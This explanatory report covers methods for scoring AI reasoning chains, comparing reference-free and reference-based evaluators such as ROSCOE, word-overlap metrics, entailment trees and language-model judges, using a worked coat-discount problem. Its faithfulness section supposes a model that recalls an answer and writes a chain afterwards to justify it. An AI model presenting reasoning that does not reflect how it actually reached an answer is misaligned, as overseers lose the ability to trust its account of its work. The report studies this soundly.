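# Scoring AI reasoning chains with and without reference solutions

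## What is scored, and what counts as a reference

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. For example, a model asked for the price of a discounted coat will work out the discount and subtract it before giving the price. Researchers call this sequence of steps a reasoning chain, a chain of thought, a trace or a rationale. Scoring a chain means judging the steps, not just the final answer. Developers use these scores to compare models, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and reward models during training.

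An evaluator assigns the score and can be a formula, a trained classifier or another language model. Some evaluators compare the chain with a worked solution that somebody wrote beforehand. Others have no such solution and must check the steps against the problem and each other.

### The coat problem

A coat costs 80 dollars. A shop takes 25% off, and a coupon takes another 10% off the reduced price. What does the buyer pay? Here are four chains that a model might write:

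- Chain A: "25% of 80 is 20. 80 minus 20 is 60. 10% of 60 is 6. 60 minus 6 is 54."
- Chain B: "Paying 75% and then 90% means paying 67.5%. 67.5% of 80 is 54."
- Chain C: "25% of 80 is 20. 80 minus 20 is 60. 10% of 80 is 8. 60 minus 8 is 52."
- Chain D: "25% of 80 is 20. 80 minus 20 is 60. 10% of 60 is 8. 60 minus 8 is 54."

The source is the problem statement and any other context the model received. A step is one unit of the chain, here one sentence. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of convention. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) set them by telling the models they studied to number their steps.

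A reference chain is a worked solution fixed in advance, against which an evaluator compares other chains. If a teacher writes chain A on the answer sheet, chain A is the reference chain. Chain B takes a different route because its main intermediate claim (the buyer pays 67.5% of the price) does not appear in A. A chain that began "the first discount is worth 20 dollars, which leaves 60" would take the same route as A with different wording. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) points out that most reasoning problems allow many routes. This causes much of the trouble with reference chains.

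### What the evaluator has in front of it

*ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) presents Meta AI's suite of 18 automatic scores for reasoning chains. In its notation, s is the source, h (for "hypothesis") is the chain under evaluation and r is the reference chain. Reference-free scores compare h with s, while reference-based scores compare h with r. Several of the reference-free scores also compare the steps of h with each other to catch repetition or contradiction.

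In practice, evaluators work with more gradations than that. At a minimum, an evaluator has only the source. It may also have the final answer, 54. With more material, it has a marking scheme, which lists the points given for specific achievements on one problem, such as one point for reaching the reduced price of 60 and another for the final 54. Examiners usually derive the scheme from a reference chain. The next level is a full reference chain. In *Omni-MATH* (2024), a benchmark of olympiad-level mathematics problems, the language model GPT-4o received the question, the standard solution and a model's solution, with both solutions split into steps, and labelled each of the model's steps. At most, an evaluator has several reference chains, such as A and B together.

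An evaluator is reference-free if it scores from the source and the chain alone, and reference-based if it also uses a reference chain or anything derived from one. An evaluator that uses the correct final answer is therefore reference-based, because that answer is the last line of a worked solution and somebody had to establish it beforehand. The final answer is a much weaker reference than chain A, though, because it doesn't commit the evaluator to a particular route. The distinction depends only on what the evaluator uses when it scores, so a classifier trained on thousands of human-labelled steps is still reference-free if it is given only the source and the chain at that point.

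Even a reference that gives only a final answer can be wrong, or can be one of several defensible answers. Yeadon and colleagues reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions for testing AI models, and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. Another question depended on the maximum number of load cycles assumed in a fatigue calculation. The official answer used ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice. A model that used one million would lose the mark even if its reasoning were sound.

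### Four qualities, and redundancy

Reasoning can be good in some respects and bad in others. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of the field, sorts the criteria for judging it into four categories: factuality, validity, coherence and utility. A single step can fail more than one of them.

A step is factual if reliable sources support the information in it. The narrower form of factuality, groundedness, is agreement with the source provided. If a document gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, a step that gives 1789 is ungrounded. In mathematics, groundedness also includes using the right numbers and constraints from the problem. The wider form covers outside knowledge that the source doesn't mention, which is harder to check when it is common sense rather than a fact one can look up.

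A step is valid if it contains no logical error. In factual and commonsense reasoning, researchers usually define validity as entailment, meaning that the step follows from earlier steps or at least does not contradict them. In mathematics, validity more often means that the step is correct. The third line of chain D, "10% of 60 is 8", is invalid.

All four lines of Chain C are correct as arithmetic, since 10% of 80 is 8 and 60 minus 8 is 52. But the chain applies the coupon to the original price when it should apply to the reduced price. Under the survey's definitions this is a failure of groundedness, and an evaluator that checked only the sums would pass the whole chain.

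A step is coherent if earlier steps have supplied what it needs. Without "80 minus 20 is 60", the next line of chain A takes 10% of an unexplained 60. The line is still true, and a reader could work out where the 60 came from, but the chain has a gap. How large a gap is tolerable is subjective. In an example from Lee and Hockenmaier, one dataset's annotators marked the step "A part of something is present in that something" as necessary and another's did not.

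Utility measures whether a step helps to reach the correct final answer. In the narrow sense, which Lee and Hockenmaier call progress, a step is useful if it belongs to a known solution. In the Game of 24, where a player combines four numbers to make 24, the move 5 + 7 = 12 counts as progress if some correct solution contains it. In the wider sense, a step's utility is its value, which is the average (or best) result when the model continues from that step many times. Calculating value requires only the correct final answer. Both kinds of utility therefore need a reference fixed in advance, while the other three qualities can be scored without one.

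Lee and Hockenmaier find that useful steps are not always valid, mainly because logically wrong steps sometimes lead to the right answer.

Redundancy is the one addition to the four. ROSCOE's list of error types includes information that may well be true but isn't required by the question. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines a redundant step as one that is valid but lacks utility. The step "80 minus 54 is 26, so the buyer saves 26 dollars" would be redundant in both senses if added to chain A.

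*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) instead calls a step redundant when the model that wrote it no longer needs it to reach the correct answer. If a model could already produce 54 after the second line of chain A, the last two lines would be redundant for that model, although a reader checking the argument would still want them. When scoring a written argument, the relevant question is whether a step is redundant for the reader.

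### Quality is not faithfulness

All of these criteria apply to the reasoning as written. They don't measure whether the chain shows how the model actually reached its answer, which researchers call faithfulness. A chain can be flawless but unfaithful, for example if a model saw the coat problem in training, recalled the answer 54, and wrote chain A afterwards to justify it. Chain C would be faithful but wrong if the model that wrote it really did take 10% of the original price.

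Nwadike and colleagues describe a simple test for faithfulness in which one alters a step that ought to matter and checks whether the final answer changes. If the answer rarely changes, the written steps are weak evidence about the computation behind them. Comparing a chain with a source or a reference chain cannot replace this test, because the comparison does not involve the model. The evaluators compared here score only quality, so a high score from any of them does not show whether a chain is faithful.

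Papers use "faithfulness" to mean different things. ROSCOE's "Faithfulness" score measures how closely the steps match the source text. *GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) uses "context faithfulness" for a step that the supplied documents support, and "process faithfulness" for a step that reflects the model's own decision process. This report uses "faithfulness" only in the sense of process faithfulness. Context faithfulness is closer to factuality and validity combined, since its definition also accepts valid deductions from the documents.

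### Why checking the answer is not enough

Chain D ends at 54, the correct price, so an evaluator that checks only the final answer gives it full marks. But the chain calculates 10% of 60 as 8 instead of 6, then 60 minus 8 as 54 instead of 52, and the second error cancels the first. Anyone who used the chain to learn what the coupon was worth would get the wrong figure, and a model that subtracts like this won't always reach the correct price.

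Chains that reach the correct answer despite a flawed step are much more common on harder problems. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of model-written mathematics solutions with annotated errors, the share of correct-answer solutions that contained an erroneous step was 3.5% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 18.8% on the harder MATH set, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes a manual analysis of 455 shortlisted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad that found even higher error rates. When OpenAI's o1 reached the right final answer, its full solution was correct 12.5% of the time. The figure was 14.3% for o3-mini and zero for o1-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0.

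Those models are old by now. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions that reached the correct answer, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. This rate is not directly comparable with the olympiad figures, which count only fully correct solutions and come from a different kind of problem. Yeadon and colleagues counted any false claim about the problem, the physics or the chain's own earlier steps as an error, even if it was made along the way and nothing later depended on it. They did not count dropping an approach or leaving out a proof as an error. Some of the 24 may therefore contain a sound argument that doesn't depend on the false claim.

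In GRACE, which covers reasoning over supplied documents and passages, 49.5% of chains with at least one step that the context did not support still reached the correct answer. Pham and colleagues built this test set from chains on which their AI judges had disagreed, so the figure describes hard cases rather than typical output. Xia and colleagues found that, on challenging problems, models specialised in mathematics could gain in answer accuracy without any overall improvement in the quality of their steps.

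### Measuring whether an evaluator is right

Researchers test an evaluator by comparing its scores with labels they trust, usually from human experts. Its errors include false rejections, where it scores a valid chain as bad, and false acceptances, where it scores a flawed chain as good.

Sensitivity is the share of flawed chains that the evaluator flags, and specificity is the share of sound chains that it leaves alone. The terms come from medical testing, with the flaw in the place of the disease. It follows that the rate of false acceptance among flawed chains is 1 minus the sensitivity, and the rate of false rejection among sound chains is 1 minus the specificity. (An author who treats soundness as the thing to detect will use the two words the other way round.)

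Of the four coat chains, A and B are sound and C and D are flawed. An answer checker flags only C, so its specificity is 100%, but its sensitivity is 50% because it misses D. A crude evaluator that flags every chain whose lines differ from chain A's catches C and D but also flags B, so its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 50%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is 75% for both evaluators, even though the first misses a flawed chain and the second flags a sound one.

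The same average can hide a serious gap in real data. In the physics set of Yeadon and colleagues, 130 chains were clean, 83 had a wrong answer and 24 had a correct answer with an error inside. A program that only compared final answers would flag the 83 and pass the rest. Its specificity would be 100%, its sensitivity 78% (83 of 107) and its balanced accuracy 89%, but it would miss all 24 chains that, like D, have a correct answer with an error inside.

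Where experts give marks instead of verdicts, the usual measure is mean absolute error, the average distance between the evaluator's mark and the expert's, whether the evaluator's is higher or lower. If the experts give the coat chains 4, 4, 2 and 2 points and the evaluator gives 4, 1, 2 and 3, the distances are 0, 3, 0 and 1, and the mean absolute error is 1 point. Most of that error comes from one harsh mark for chain B, which can't be seen from the average alone.

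Many evaluators give a continuous score, with no built-in cut-off between good and bad. Somers' D measures how well such a score separates the two groups. Draw one sound chain and one flawed chain at random. Somers' D is the probability that the sound one scores higher minus the probability that the flawed one does:

D = P(sound scores higher) − P(flawed scores higher)

The statistic D runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no separation between sound and flawed chains. Suppose an evaluator gives sound chains A and B scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and flawed chains C and D scores of 0.5 and 0.8. These scores order three of the four sound-flawed pairs correctly and one, B and D, incorrectly, so the statistic is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

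Newson (2002), in *Parameters behind “nonparametric” statistics*, shows how this relates to a more familiar quantity, the AUC. As the cut-off moves, sensitivity rises and specificity falls, and the AUC is the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity. It equals the share of pairs in the correct order, with ties counting as half. For a two-way label such as sound or flawed,

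D = 2 × AUC − 1

A Somers' D of 0.36 therefore corresponds to an AUC of 0.68, which means the score orders 68% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

Golovneva and colleagues chose Somers' D for ROSCOE because a two-valued label produces many ties, which limit the values that the more common Kendall's tau can reach. Their summary tables report the highest value across error types for each dataset, so those figures are best cases. A high D also does not provide a usable cut-off. Golovneva and colleagues found that scores separated altered chains from intact ones well within a dataset, but a repetition threshold set on one dataset would have rejected nearly every chain in another, including the intact ones.

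## Comparing a chain with a reference chain

Reference-based methods compare the model's chain with a reference chain and produce a score. Most split both chains into parts, choose which kind of part to compare, pair the parts up, score each pair and combine the scores. If a verdict is needed, a cut-off is applied to the combined score. In the coat problem, with chain A as the reference, a good method would score the valid chain B above the flawed chains C and D.

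### The procedure

Splitting a chain into steps is easy when the model numbers them, but reasoning models, which think at length before they answer, often don't. *MM-THEBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason about images, therefore has a judge divide all of the thinking into steps before the comparison. Errors in this division affect the score.

The unit of comparison can be a word, a claim, a step or the whole chain. A single step can contain several claims. *RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) discusses a step in which a model classifies the moon as a moon and Earth as a planet, then concludes that both are planets. The paper splits this step into two true premises and a false conclusion, a difference that comparing whole sentences would obscure. Its scores are reference-free, but the same units work for comparison with a reference chain.

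To pair the parts, most methods compare each part of one chain with every part of the other and keep the best match. The direction matters. Precision is the share of the model's chain that has a counterpart in the reference chain, and recall is the share of the reference chain that has a counterpart in the model's. A model that writes only the first line of chain A has perfect precision and poor recall. If it writes all of chain A and then ten lines of speculation, it has perfect recall and poor precision. The F1 score combines the two:

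F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Papers do not always use these names the same way. In *Evaluating MLLMs with Multimodal Multi-image Reasoning Benchmark* (2025), "precision" is the share of reference steps that appear in the model's chain, which most researchers call recall. Under that formula, extra false steps do not lower the score.

A chain's overall score is usually the average or the minimum of its pair scores. If nine steps match the reference perfectly and a tenth scores 0.2, the average is 0.92 and the minimum is 0.2. The minimum suits an argument that fails if any step fails, but it lets one badly matched step decide the whole score. Thresholds need to be retuned for each kind of problem, since those that worked on one of ROSCOE's datasets failed on another.

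### Counting shared words

The oldest scores still in use, BLEU and ROUGE, come from machine translation and text summarisation. Both count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. *Explaining Documents' Relevance to Search Queries* (2021) states the assumption behind them, that an explanation is more likely to be good if it shares more words and n-grams with the reference.

ROUGE-1 counts single words. The calculation below ignores punctuation and percent signs and treats each number, including 67.5, as one token. A repeated token can match only as many times as it appears in the chain where it is less frequent. Chain A has 20 tokens.

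| Chain | Sound? | Tokens | Shared with A | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | yes | 13 | 4 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| C | no | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | no | 20 | 18 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Chain B shares only "of", "80", "is" and "54" with chain A. Chain D has an 8 where A has a 6 in two tokens, and its whole error lies in those tokens. The ranking is therefore the reverse of the correct one, and any cut-off that accepts B also accepts C and D. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, gives the same three values here.

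BLEU measures precision and lowers the score of a text shorter than the reference, so it in effect penalizes chain B for being concise. B's single-word precision is 0.31, but its score falls to 0.18 because it has 13 tokens to A's 20.

Word overlap also fails when two chains take the same route in different words. The sentence "the first discount is worth 20 dollars, which leaves 60" makes the same claims as the first two lines of chain A, but its ROUGE-1 F1 against those lines is 0.30.

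### Comparing meaning instead of words

Later scores try to solve the wording problem with language models. BERTScore turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context, and matches it with the most similar token in the other text. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. "Leaves 60" and "is 60" can match even though they share only one word.

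BARTScore gives one text to a language model called BART and averages the log-probabilities that BART then assigns to the tokens of the other. The score is high if the reference chain makes the chain being scored easy to predict. BLEURT is a model trained to output a similarity rating directly, partly using Wikipedia sentences that its developers had altered.

In *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021) tested how well such scores agree with human readers. They asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how some events affect the probability of others. A second group rated the explanations from 1 to 7 for informativeness and clarity. The researchers used top-rated explanations as references and computed Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two rankings agree on a scale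 from −1 to 1, between each metric's scores and the human ratings. For informativeness, the correlation was 0.31 for BLEU-1, 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.37 for BERTScore and 0.39 for BLEURT. All four correlations were lower for clarity.

Two explanations from the study show that word overlap can give a higher score to the less informative explanation. One participant wrote "Subsidy and harvest independently affect cost. Cost affects buys." Readers gave it 6 for informativeness, but its ROUGE-1 score was 0.16. Another wrote "The harvest and subsidy contribute to the cost, cost then buys??" Readers gave it 2, but its ROUGE-1 score was higher, at 0.36. BLEURT ranked the two in the same order as the readers, with scores of 0.56 and 0.30.

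The raters in this study agreed with each other only moderately, even after the researchers dropped the explanations that divided them most, so no score could have come close to a correlation of 1. The texts were also human descriptions of diagrams, so they are only indirect evidence about reasoning chains. *e-ViL* (2021) provides more direct evidence, with human ratings of 3,566 explanations that models wrote for their answers to questions about images. On one of its datasets, VCR, neither BLEU nor ROUGE had a statistically significant correlation with human judgement. The paper suggests that this is because VCR's explanations are more complex or speculative, so there are more ways to explain the same thing. In *Chain of Explanation* (2022), which used 68 explanations of hateful posts, BERTScore and BLEURT again did better than word overlap.

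Researchers kept using the older scores after these results, partly to compare their work with earlier papers. *Tell Me Why* (2024), on explanations for public-health fact-checks, acknowledges that automatic metrics generally correlate poorly with human ratings and calls ROUGE problematic because it relies on exact matches, but follows common practice and reports such metrics anyway. For scoring reasoning, BLEU and ROUGE now serve mainly as baselines that a new method should beat. Embeddings are still used as components of other methods.

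### ROSCOE's step alignment

BERTScore and its relatives compare two texts as wholes. Golovneva and colleagues moved the comparison to steps. ROSCOE embeds every step of the model's chain h and the reference chain r, finds the reference step most similar to each step of h, and rescales the cosine so that it runs from 0 to 1:

r-align(hᵢ → r) = [1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)] / 2

The arrow can also point from the reference chain to the model's chain, or from either chain to the source s. The main reference-based scores follow from this one quantity, or from the cosine itself. For a model's chain of N steps:

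| Score | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Alignment | (1/N) Σᵢ r-align(hᵢ → r) | average match of the chain's steps to the reference |
| Redundancy | minᵢ r-align(hᵢ → r) | match of the chain's worst-matched step |
| Missing Step | minₖ r-align(rₖ → h) | match of the reference step that the chain covers worst |
| Semantic Coverage-Chain | [1 + cos(r, h)] / 2 | similarity of the two chains, each embedded whole |
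| Semantic Coverage-Step | \|average r-align(rₖ → s) − average r-align(hᵢ → s)\| | difference in how closely the two chains stick to the source |

In the first four, 1 is the best value. Semantic Coverage-Step is a difference, so by its formula 0 means that the two chains are equally close to the source. It doesn't compare their content, so two chains can score 0 while making quite different claims about the problem.

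Suppose, using invented numbers, that chain B's first line has a best cosine of 0.2 with any line of A, and its second line has a best cosine of 0.8. Rescaling these gives alignments of 0.6 and 0.9, so Reasoning Alignment is 0.75 and Redundancy is 0.6. The rescaling makes poor matches look better than they are. A step with a cosine of 0, which has nothing in common with the reference, still gets 0.5.

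The Redundancy score is meant to find steps that the solution does not need. But the score is the weakest alignment of any step to the reference, so a step on another route counts as redundant by definition. Chain B's first line would be its most redundant step, even though its whole solution depends on that line. A chain that repeated "80 minus 20 is 60" would not lower its score, because both copies match the same line of A. ROSCOE has separate scores for repetition.

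The comparison depends on embeddings that can distinguish "10% of 60 is 6" from "10% of 60 is 8", which differ in a single token. Golovneva and colleagues therefore fine-tuned an embedding model called SimCSE to place a problem close to its reference chain and far from a copy of that chain with an error inserted. They trained it on whole chains, but most of ROSCOE's reference-based scores apply it to single steps.

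### Matching proofs by their structure

A list of steps doesn't show which earlier facts each step uses. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) introduced EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions with proofs written as trees that record these links. The leaves are given facts, each inner node is a conclusion that follows from the nodes below it, and the root is the answer stated as a sentence. One small tree combines two facts into "Eruptions block sunlight", then combines that with a third fact to reach the root. Annotators took about 20 minutes per question.

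To score a model's tree, a program first aligns its intermediate conclusions with those of the reference tree. It collects the leaves beneath each conclusion and pairs conclusions whose leaves overlap most. The measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of shared leaves divided by the number of leaves in either set. If the model's conclusion depends on facts 2 and 5 and the reference conclusion on facts 2, 4 and 5, the similarity is 2/3. Wording plays no part in this alignment. The program then computes four scores:

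- Leaves: did the model use the same facts?
- Steps: does each step take exactly the same inputs as the aligned reference step?
- Intermediates: is each intermediate conclusion close in meaning to its counterpart, with a BLEURT score above 0.28?
- Overall: 1 if everything in the first three is correct, otherwise 0.

The first three each have an F1 score and a stricter "AllCorrect" score, which is 1 only when the F1 is perfect. Dalvi and colleagues chose the 0.28 threshold using some of their hand-labelled sentence pairs, and it reached an F1 of 89% on the rest.

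We can draw the coat problem the same way, with the original price, the first discount and the coupon as leaves. Chain A combines the price and the first discount to get 60, combines 60 and the coupon to get 6, and then subtracts. Chain C uses the original price in the coupon step, where A uses the reduced price. The drawing shows this wrong input even though C's wording is 80% the same as A's. The main advantage of comparing structure is that it exposes steps that use the wrong facts, however they are worded.

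Chain D has the same tree as A, so structure alone gives it full marks. Only comparing the intermediate conclusions could catch the error, but "the coupon is worth 8 dollars" would probably pass a threshold of 0.28 when compared with "the coupon is worth 6 dollars". Chain B uses the same three leaves, but it combines the two discounts before applying them to the price, so none of its steps has the same inputs as a step in A.

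Dalvi and colleagues knew that the method would misjudge trees like B's. As an approximation, they treated the reference tree and its reorderings as the only valid answer, and restricted the facts available to the model so that other trees would be hard to build. Even so, people who rated 50 of the model's trees from the easiest task, where it received only the facts it needed, found 58% entirely correct. The automatic score for that task was 35.6%. Some reference trees combine three facts in a single step where the model took two steps. The model's tree can then score 100% on leaves and 0% on steps and still be valid.

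The alignment can also make a score too high. *METGEN* (2022) describes a predicted tree with an invalid first step that uses an irrelevant fact. The scoring program aligned both of the tree's conclusions with the root of the reference tree, and gave the tree a perfect Intermediates F1 but a Steps F1 of 0. *METGEN* therefore relies mainly on the AllCorrect scores and on manual evaluation. Other work on the dataset, such as *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022), uses the same official scoring code, which keeps results comparable but repeats the code's mistakes.

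Translating steps into formal logic removes the need to judge their similarity. PrOntoQA is a set of artificial questions built from a few sentence patterns, such as "Every cat is a carnivore" and "Fae is a cat", so a program can translate each sentence of a model's chain into a logical formula and look for that formula in the reference proof. The program can also check that the formula follows from earlier ones. People wrote FOLIO's premises and conclusions in more natural language. FOLIO supplies formulas for those sentences but not a full proof, so it is better suited to checking conclusions than to matching steps. The more freely a model writes, the harder it is to translate its sentences without error.

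### Inferring the structure from ordinary text

Few problems come with a tree, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, try to recover something similar from ordinary reasoning chains. Their reference chains are explanations that models generated and people then filtered for correctness and clear structure. The prompt for the model under test includes a reference chain as an example to imitate.

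The score compares patterns of relations between steps. For every pair of steps within a chain, an entailment model estimates the probabilities that one entails the other, contradicts it or is neutral to it. The entropy of those three probabilities measures how uncertain the entailment model is:

H = −(p_E log₂ p_E + p_C log₂ p_C + p_N log₂ p_N)

Scaling the entropies for all pairs in the model's chain to add up to 1 gives one distribution, and doing the same for the reference chain gives another. The Alignment Score is 100 × (1 − D), where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ.

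Wang and colleagues calculated the Alignment Score for eight models on 1,024 multiple-choice science questions. Each model's average score correlated strongly with its results on other benchmarks (0.88 with the mathematics set MATH, 0.83 with GPQA and 0.87 with MMLU). But eight models is a small sample, and their average scores differ little. On questions that need three reasoning steps, Falcon-7B answered 23% correctly and had an average score of 73, while GPT-4o answered 93% correctly and averaged 79. The scores of individual chains varied by about 13 points around those averages.

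The formula also discards the most useful part of the entailment model's output, which is whether two steps entail or contradict each other. If one pair of steps is 98% likely to be an entailment and another is 98% likely to be a contradiction, with the remaining probability split evenly, both have an entropy of 0.16. A chain that contradicts itself can therefore have the same pattern of entropies as a consistent one, which makes the score weak evidence about a single chain. Because the calculation never compares a step of one chain with a step of the other, a high score also doesn't show that the two chains make the same claims.

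### Judges that compare steps

Since about 2024, many researchers have used a language model as a judge to compare the two chains. A capable model can recognise a paraphrase without a similarity threshold and can detect an 8 that should have been a 6.

*LlamaV-o1* (2025) introduces a model for reasoning about images and a benchmark, VRC-Bench, that scores chains against a reference. The paper argues that reference-free scoring is flexible but can give a high score to a chain whose steps follow in a sensible order, even after a minor error has derailed it. With a verified reference chain, the judge can look for that error by comparing the two chains. The benchmark has more than 1,000 problems with 4,173 reference steps. GPT-4o wrote the first versions, and human verifiers corrected over 25% of the data.

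GPT-4o is also the judge. It compares the model's chain with the reference chain and scores it from 1 to 10 on each of ten attributes, most of them named after ROSCOE's: two kinds of faithfulness, informativeness, repetition, hallucination, redundancy, semantic coverage, reasoning alignment, commonsense and missing steps. The final score is the average. The meanings of the names have partly changed. For example, "faithfulness" here measures how well the chain's steps match the reference steps, whereas ROSCOE compared them with the problem.

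Averaging weakens *LlamaV-o1*'s case for references. If an error lowers a chain's mark by four points on one attribute and leaves the others unchanged, the final score falls by only 0.4. In an example from the judge's instructions, a chain gets the lowest mark on eight attributes but a 9 for both repetition and redundancy, which raises its average to 2.6. At least three attributes (step faithfulness, semantic coverage and reasoning alignment) are slightly different wordings of the same measure, agreement with the reference, so a chain that takes another route could lose points three times for the same departure.

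Using one model in several roles is also a concern. GPT-4o had the highest score on the benchmark for its reasoning steps, 76.7 against 72.1 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although Claude gave more correct final answers (61.4% against 59.3%). GPT-4o may have reasoned better, but it had also drafted the reference chains and awarded the marks, which may have raised its score. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

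Later benchmarks give the judge smaller tasks. *MM-THEBench* shows the judge one reference step at a time, along with all of the model's steps, or groups of them when the chain is very long. The judge also works through a rubric, a list of requirements, and decides whether a hallucination caused each failure to meet one.

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) checked this kind of procedure against human graders. Its benchmark asks where a photograph was taken, and its reference chains are 800 explanations by three top players of the geography game GeoGuessr, including the 2025 world champion. A judge rates each of the model's steps from 0 to 100 for its similarity to the whole reference chain, and precision is the average of these ratings. Recall is the average when each reference step is rated against the model's whole chain.

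The judge was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Over 225 pairs of chains, its scores had a correlation of 0.69 with those of human experts and differed from them by about 12 points on average. When Talreja and colleagues had the judge score two entire chains at once, as *LlamaV-o1* does, its scores were further from the human grades. A method that needs less compute, which extracts key points from each step and compares their embeddings, had a correlation of 0.68, almost matching the step-by-step judge.

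They also scored several kinds of chain whose quality they knew in advance, which makes the scale easier to interpret. A paraphrase of the reference chain had an F1 of 97.9, and a chain about a different place had 1.9. A language model given the location but not the photograph had to invent its evidence, and its chain scored 18.1. The best AI model, GPT-4.1, scored 43.7.

The human experts, scored against each other on the same photographs, averaged 56.7. Each expert named the right country at least 90% of the time, so wrong answers explain little of the gap between 56.7 and 100. They mostly picked out different clues, all of which could be valid. GPT-4.1's score of 43.7 on this benchmark is therefore better compared with 56.7 than with 100.

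## Why one reference chain rejects valid reasoning

Valid chains can score poorly against each other, as those of the GeoGuessr experts did. Any score that compares a chain with a single reference chain has this weakness. The argument has four premises:

1. Most problems have many valid chains.
2. A reference chain records one of them.
3. The score measures how close a chain is to that reference chain.
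4. Closeness does not track validity. A valid chain can be far from the reference, and a flawed chain can be close to it.

The score will therefore give both false rejections and false acceptances. False rejections occur only when a problem has several valid chains, since otherwise every valid chain would match the reference. False acceptances can occur even when only one chain is valid. For example, chain D follows chain A line by line with two wrong sums, and it would be just as close to A if the coat problem had no other solution. So adding reference chains can reduce false rejections but not false acceptances. If the evaluator keeps the best match, each extra reference can raise a chain's score but never lower it, whether the chain is sound or flawed.

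The fourth premise needs a qualification, because closeness to the reference carries some information on average. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) introduces STEPSTEM, 283 graduate-level science and engineering problems that combine text and images, and compares models' chains with expert-verified solutions. Chains from GPT-5.4, paired with an image generator, averaged 78.4 out of 100 when the final answer was right and 68.8 when it was wrong. A gap of about ten points is useful for comparing large groups of chains but is weak evidence about any single chain.

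Some scores have names that suggest validity but measure closeness to a reference. *Seeing is Not Reasoning* (Dong, Yi and colleagues, 2025) defines a "Path Validity Rate" for reasoning about physical scenes as the share of links between a model's steps that also appear in a graph of reference solutions. A valid link that is missing from the graph therefore lowers the rate.

### How many valid chains a problem has

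Suppose a shopper buys the 80-dollar coat at 25% off and a 50-dollar hat at 10% off. One solution has five steps:

- Coat: "25% of 80 is 20", then "80 minus 20 is 60".
- Hat: "10% of 50 is 5", then "50 minus 5 is 45".
- Total: "60 plus 45 is 105".

The two coat steps must stay in order, and so must the two hat steps, but neither pair depends on the other. A writer can therefore choose any two of the first four positions for the coat steps, which gives 4! / (2! × 2!) = 6 orders. The number grows quickly with length. Two independent five-step branches can be combined in 252 orders.

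The writer can also group the steps differently. Five steps have four gaps, and at each gap the writer either starts a new block or continues the old one, so there are 2⁴ = 16 groupings. Combined with the six orders, this gives 96 ways to lay out the same five claims without changing the wording or the route.

Valid solutions to the same problem can also take different routes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted these routes for 80 problems from the AMC and AIME, two American school mathematics competitions. They collected human solutions from the website Art of Problem Solving and grouped them by the decisive step in each argument, ignoring differences in algebra, order of calculation and level of detail. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) uses a similar criterion, treating two solutions as one approach if they share a core mechanism and differ only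 in style.

Yang and colleagues found 217 strategies, or 2.7 per problem. Geometry had the most, at 3.3 per problem, and combinatorics the fewest, at 2.3. They deliberately included some problems with only one recorded solution, so the average does not describe competition problems in general. Four AI models then produced 50 valid strategies missing from the human set, which raises the overall average to 3.3. This is a minimum, because more people or models might find more.

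One of the 80 problems asks how many towers of eight cubes a child can build from two red, three blue and four green cubes, leaving one cube out. Here are two routes to the answer:

- Every tower of eight corresponds to exactly one arrangement of all nine cubes, because the unused cube can go on top. The answer is 9! / (2! × 3! × 4!) = 1,260.
- The unused cube is red, blue or green. These cases give 280, 420 and 560 towers, which add up to 1,260.

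Apart from the numbers in the problem, these calculations share only the final answer. If the reference chain takes the first route, it does not contain 280, 420 or 560.

A longer list of human solutions would not always help. Another problem asks for the probability that someone who tosses a coin eight times, stepping right for heads and left for tails, reaches position 4 at some point. The four strategies in the human set mostly count cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro instead used the reflection principle, which pairs each path that reaches 4 and ends below it with a path that ends above 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 used a recursive calculation. Both models got the correct answer, 23/128, with strategies that were not in the human set.

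### What better alignment can absorb

Order is the easiest kind of variation to handle. ROSCOE matches each step with the most similar reference step, wherever it appears, so all six orders of the coat and hat steps get the same alignment score. But some methods, such as the one *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* uses for text, only move forward through both chains as they pair steps. If the reference handles the coat first and the model handles the hat first, a forward-only method can correctly pair the coat steps or the hat steps, but not both, so at most three of the five steps match their true counterparts.

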